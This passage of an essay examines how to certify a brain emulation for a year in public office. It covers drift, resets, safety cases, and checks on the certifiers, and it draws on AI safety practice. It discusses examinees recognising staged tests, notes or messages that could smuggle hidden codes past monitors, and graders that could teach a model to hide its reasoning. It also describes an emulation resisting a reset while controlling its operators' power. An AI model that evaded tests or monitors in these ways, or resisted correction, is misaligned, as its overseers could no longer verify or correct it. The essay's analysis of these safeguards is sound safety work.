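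Hanson and Hughes touched on drift while arguing about how to share wealth among copies. Hanson thought copies of one person would diverge quickly enough that we should mostly treat them as separate individuals. Hughes agreed, but thought it would depend on how closely they were connected, and that tightly networked copies might never develop separate identities. Neither gave a rate of divergence or any evidence for one. If Hanson is right, copies that have worked separately for a year each need their own retest. If Hughes's networked copies are possible, they could all drift together, and examiners would have to compare them with the saved original because comparing them only with one another would not reveal the change.

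Lawyers provide some indirect evidence. According to Levin, their colleagues, clients and type of office strongly affect how they behave after admission to the bar. The engineer's certifier should therefore also look at changes in her job. If a new minister starts shouting at her every morning, she may need a retest well before the year is up.

Retesting an emulation is easier in one way than retesting a person. Examiners can save an emulated engineer's state one evening and test copies of it overnight without the working engineer ever learning of the test. But the copies will remember everything she has learned on the job, including what a real storm looks like and perhaps what her predecessors' examiners liked to do. They may therefore recognize a staged storm that would have fooled her months earlier.

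The alternative is to return her to the saved state that passed the original tests, so that the original evidence applies again. As Hanson objected, she would lose what she had learned. She could leave notes for her restored self, but if she had come to hate the government, the notes could pass on her reasons. Examiners could allow only short, factual notes that anyone can read. Shulman similarly suggested that emulations monitoring a treaty send only public messages too short to contain a code.

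Resets don't repair a fault that was there from the start, and they may make it easier to exploit, because other people keep their memories. If a contractor finds the exact words that persuade her to take a bribe, he can use them again after every reset. An ordinary official who had been cheated once would at least be suspicious the second time.

She also loses a year of her life in a reset. Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before operators created them, so the engineer could consent to resets before she took the job. She might still object when the date came, after a year of friendships she was about to forget. The operators would then be trying to reset an unwilling person who controls their electricity, and her earlier consent would help them little in practice.

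### Writing down the whole argument

A single probability based on test scores, internal recordings and promises about resets is hard for anyone else to check. Engineers in safety-critical industries write a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

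The engineer's safety case might start from the claim that appointing her for a year is safe enough, and break it into smaller claims. One is that her breach rate in staged situations is low. Another is that she either didn't recognise those situations or would have behaved the same way if she had. The case must also show that she will continue to behave well through a year in power, and that others could limit the damage if she didn't. Under each claim, the writers give their evidence and the best objections they know of, so that a critic can see if there is little evidence for, say, the claim about her conduct in power.

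Laying out the argument this way also shows how doubts add up. If the conclusion depends on five independent claims and the certifier is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are true is only 95%. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, the certifier would have to be 99.98% sure of each claim. A good safety case therefore includes protections that would still work if one of the claims about her character were false.

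OpenAI published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026, the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models are complex in new ways.

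The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several measures that would suit an emulation. Developers should track how often a model recognises tests, and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what a model did. The engineer's examiners could use the same rules, for example by halting certification if her copies recognised more than a set share of the staged situations as tests.

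The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. In the research stage, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it gives more weight to alignment as the model gets more access. A government could promote the engineer in the same way, but her conduct under close containment would be weak evidence of what she would do without it.

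In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks it would be a huge improvement on current practice if the company carried it out in full. That seems fair, because a written argument is easier to attack than a reassuring summary, although the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

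### Who certifies the certifier

A certifier can be incompetent, biased or corrupt, and one remedy is to test it too. Other researchers could prepare 100 versions of the engineer with different hidden faults, mix them with sound versions, and submit them all unlabeled. If the certifier rejects all 100 faulty versions, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it would pass fewer than 3% of minds with faults like those. If that bound holds and the certifier passes 99% of sound minds, a pass would raise a 90% prior probability that a mind is sound to at least 99.7%, which makes it much more informative than the test that 60% of bad minds passed. But the researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and they would be deliberately creating people with damaged characters.

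The testers also need some independence from the method they are testing. The National Research Council wanted much of the research on detecting deception to go to an organisation that wasn't responsible for catching liars or committed to a particular technique. Critics of integrity tests had a similar worry, because much of the evidence for the tests came from the companies that sell them.

Having several certifiers may not help if applicants can choose among them. People rejected by one state's bar sometimes gain admission in another. Ohio rejected 47 applicants on character grounds from 1993 to 2005 and barred only 12 of them from applying again. Emulation companies would look for the most lenient certifier. A government could prevent this by assigning certifiers to applicants.

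AI companies are still working out their own answer. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also wants international standards that define high-quality evidence. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Shared standards would make it harder for one company to judge its own work leniently, but the body may be slow to adopt a rule that all three founders dislike.

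To enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other, Shulman proposes monitoring teams made up of copies from each side. All members would see the same information, and each would have a separate way to warn the outside world. This approach doesn't require a certifier everyone trusts, so the engineer's examiners could include people chosen by the government, the opposition and a neighbouring country, each free to publish an objection. They would be unlikely to join in covering up a bribe, but they could still all be wrong about her for the same reason if they all relied on the same staged situations and she had realised they were staged.
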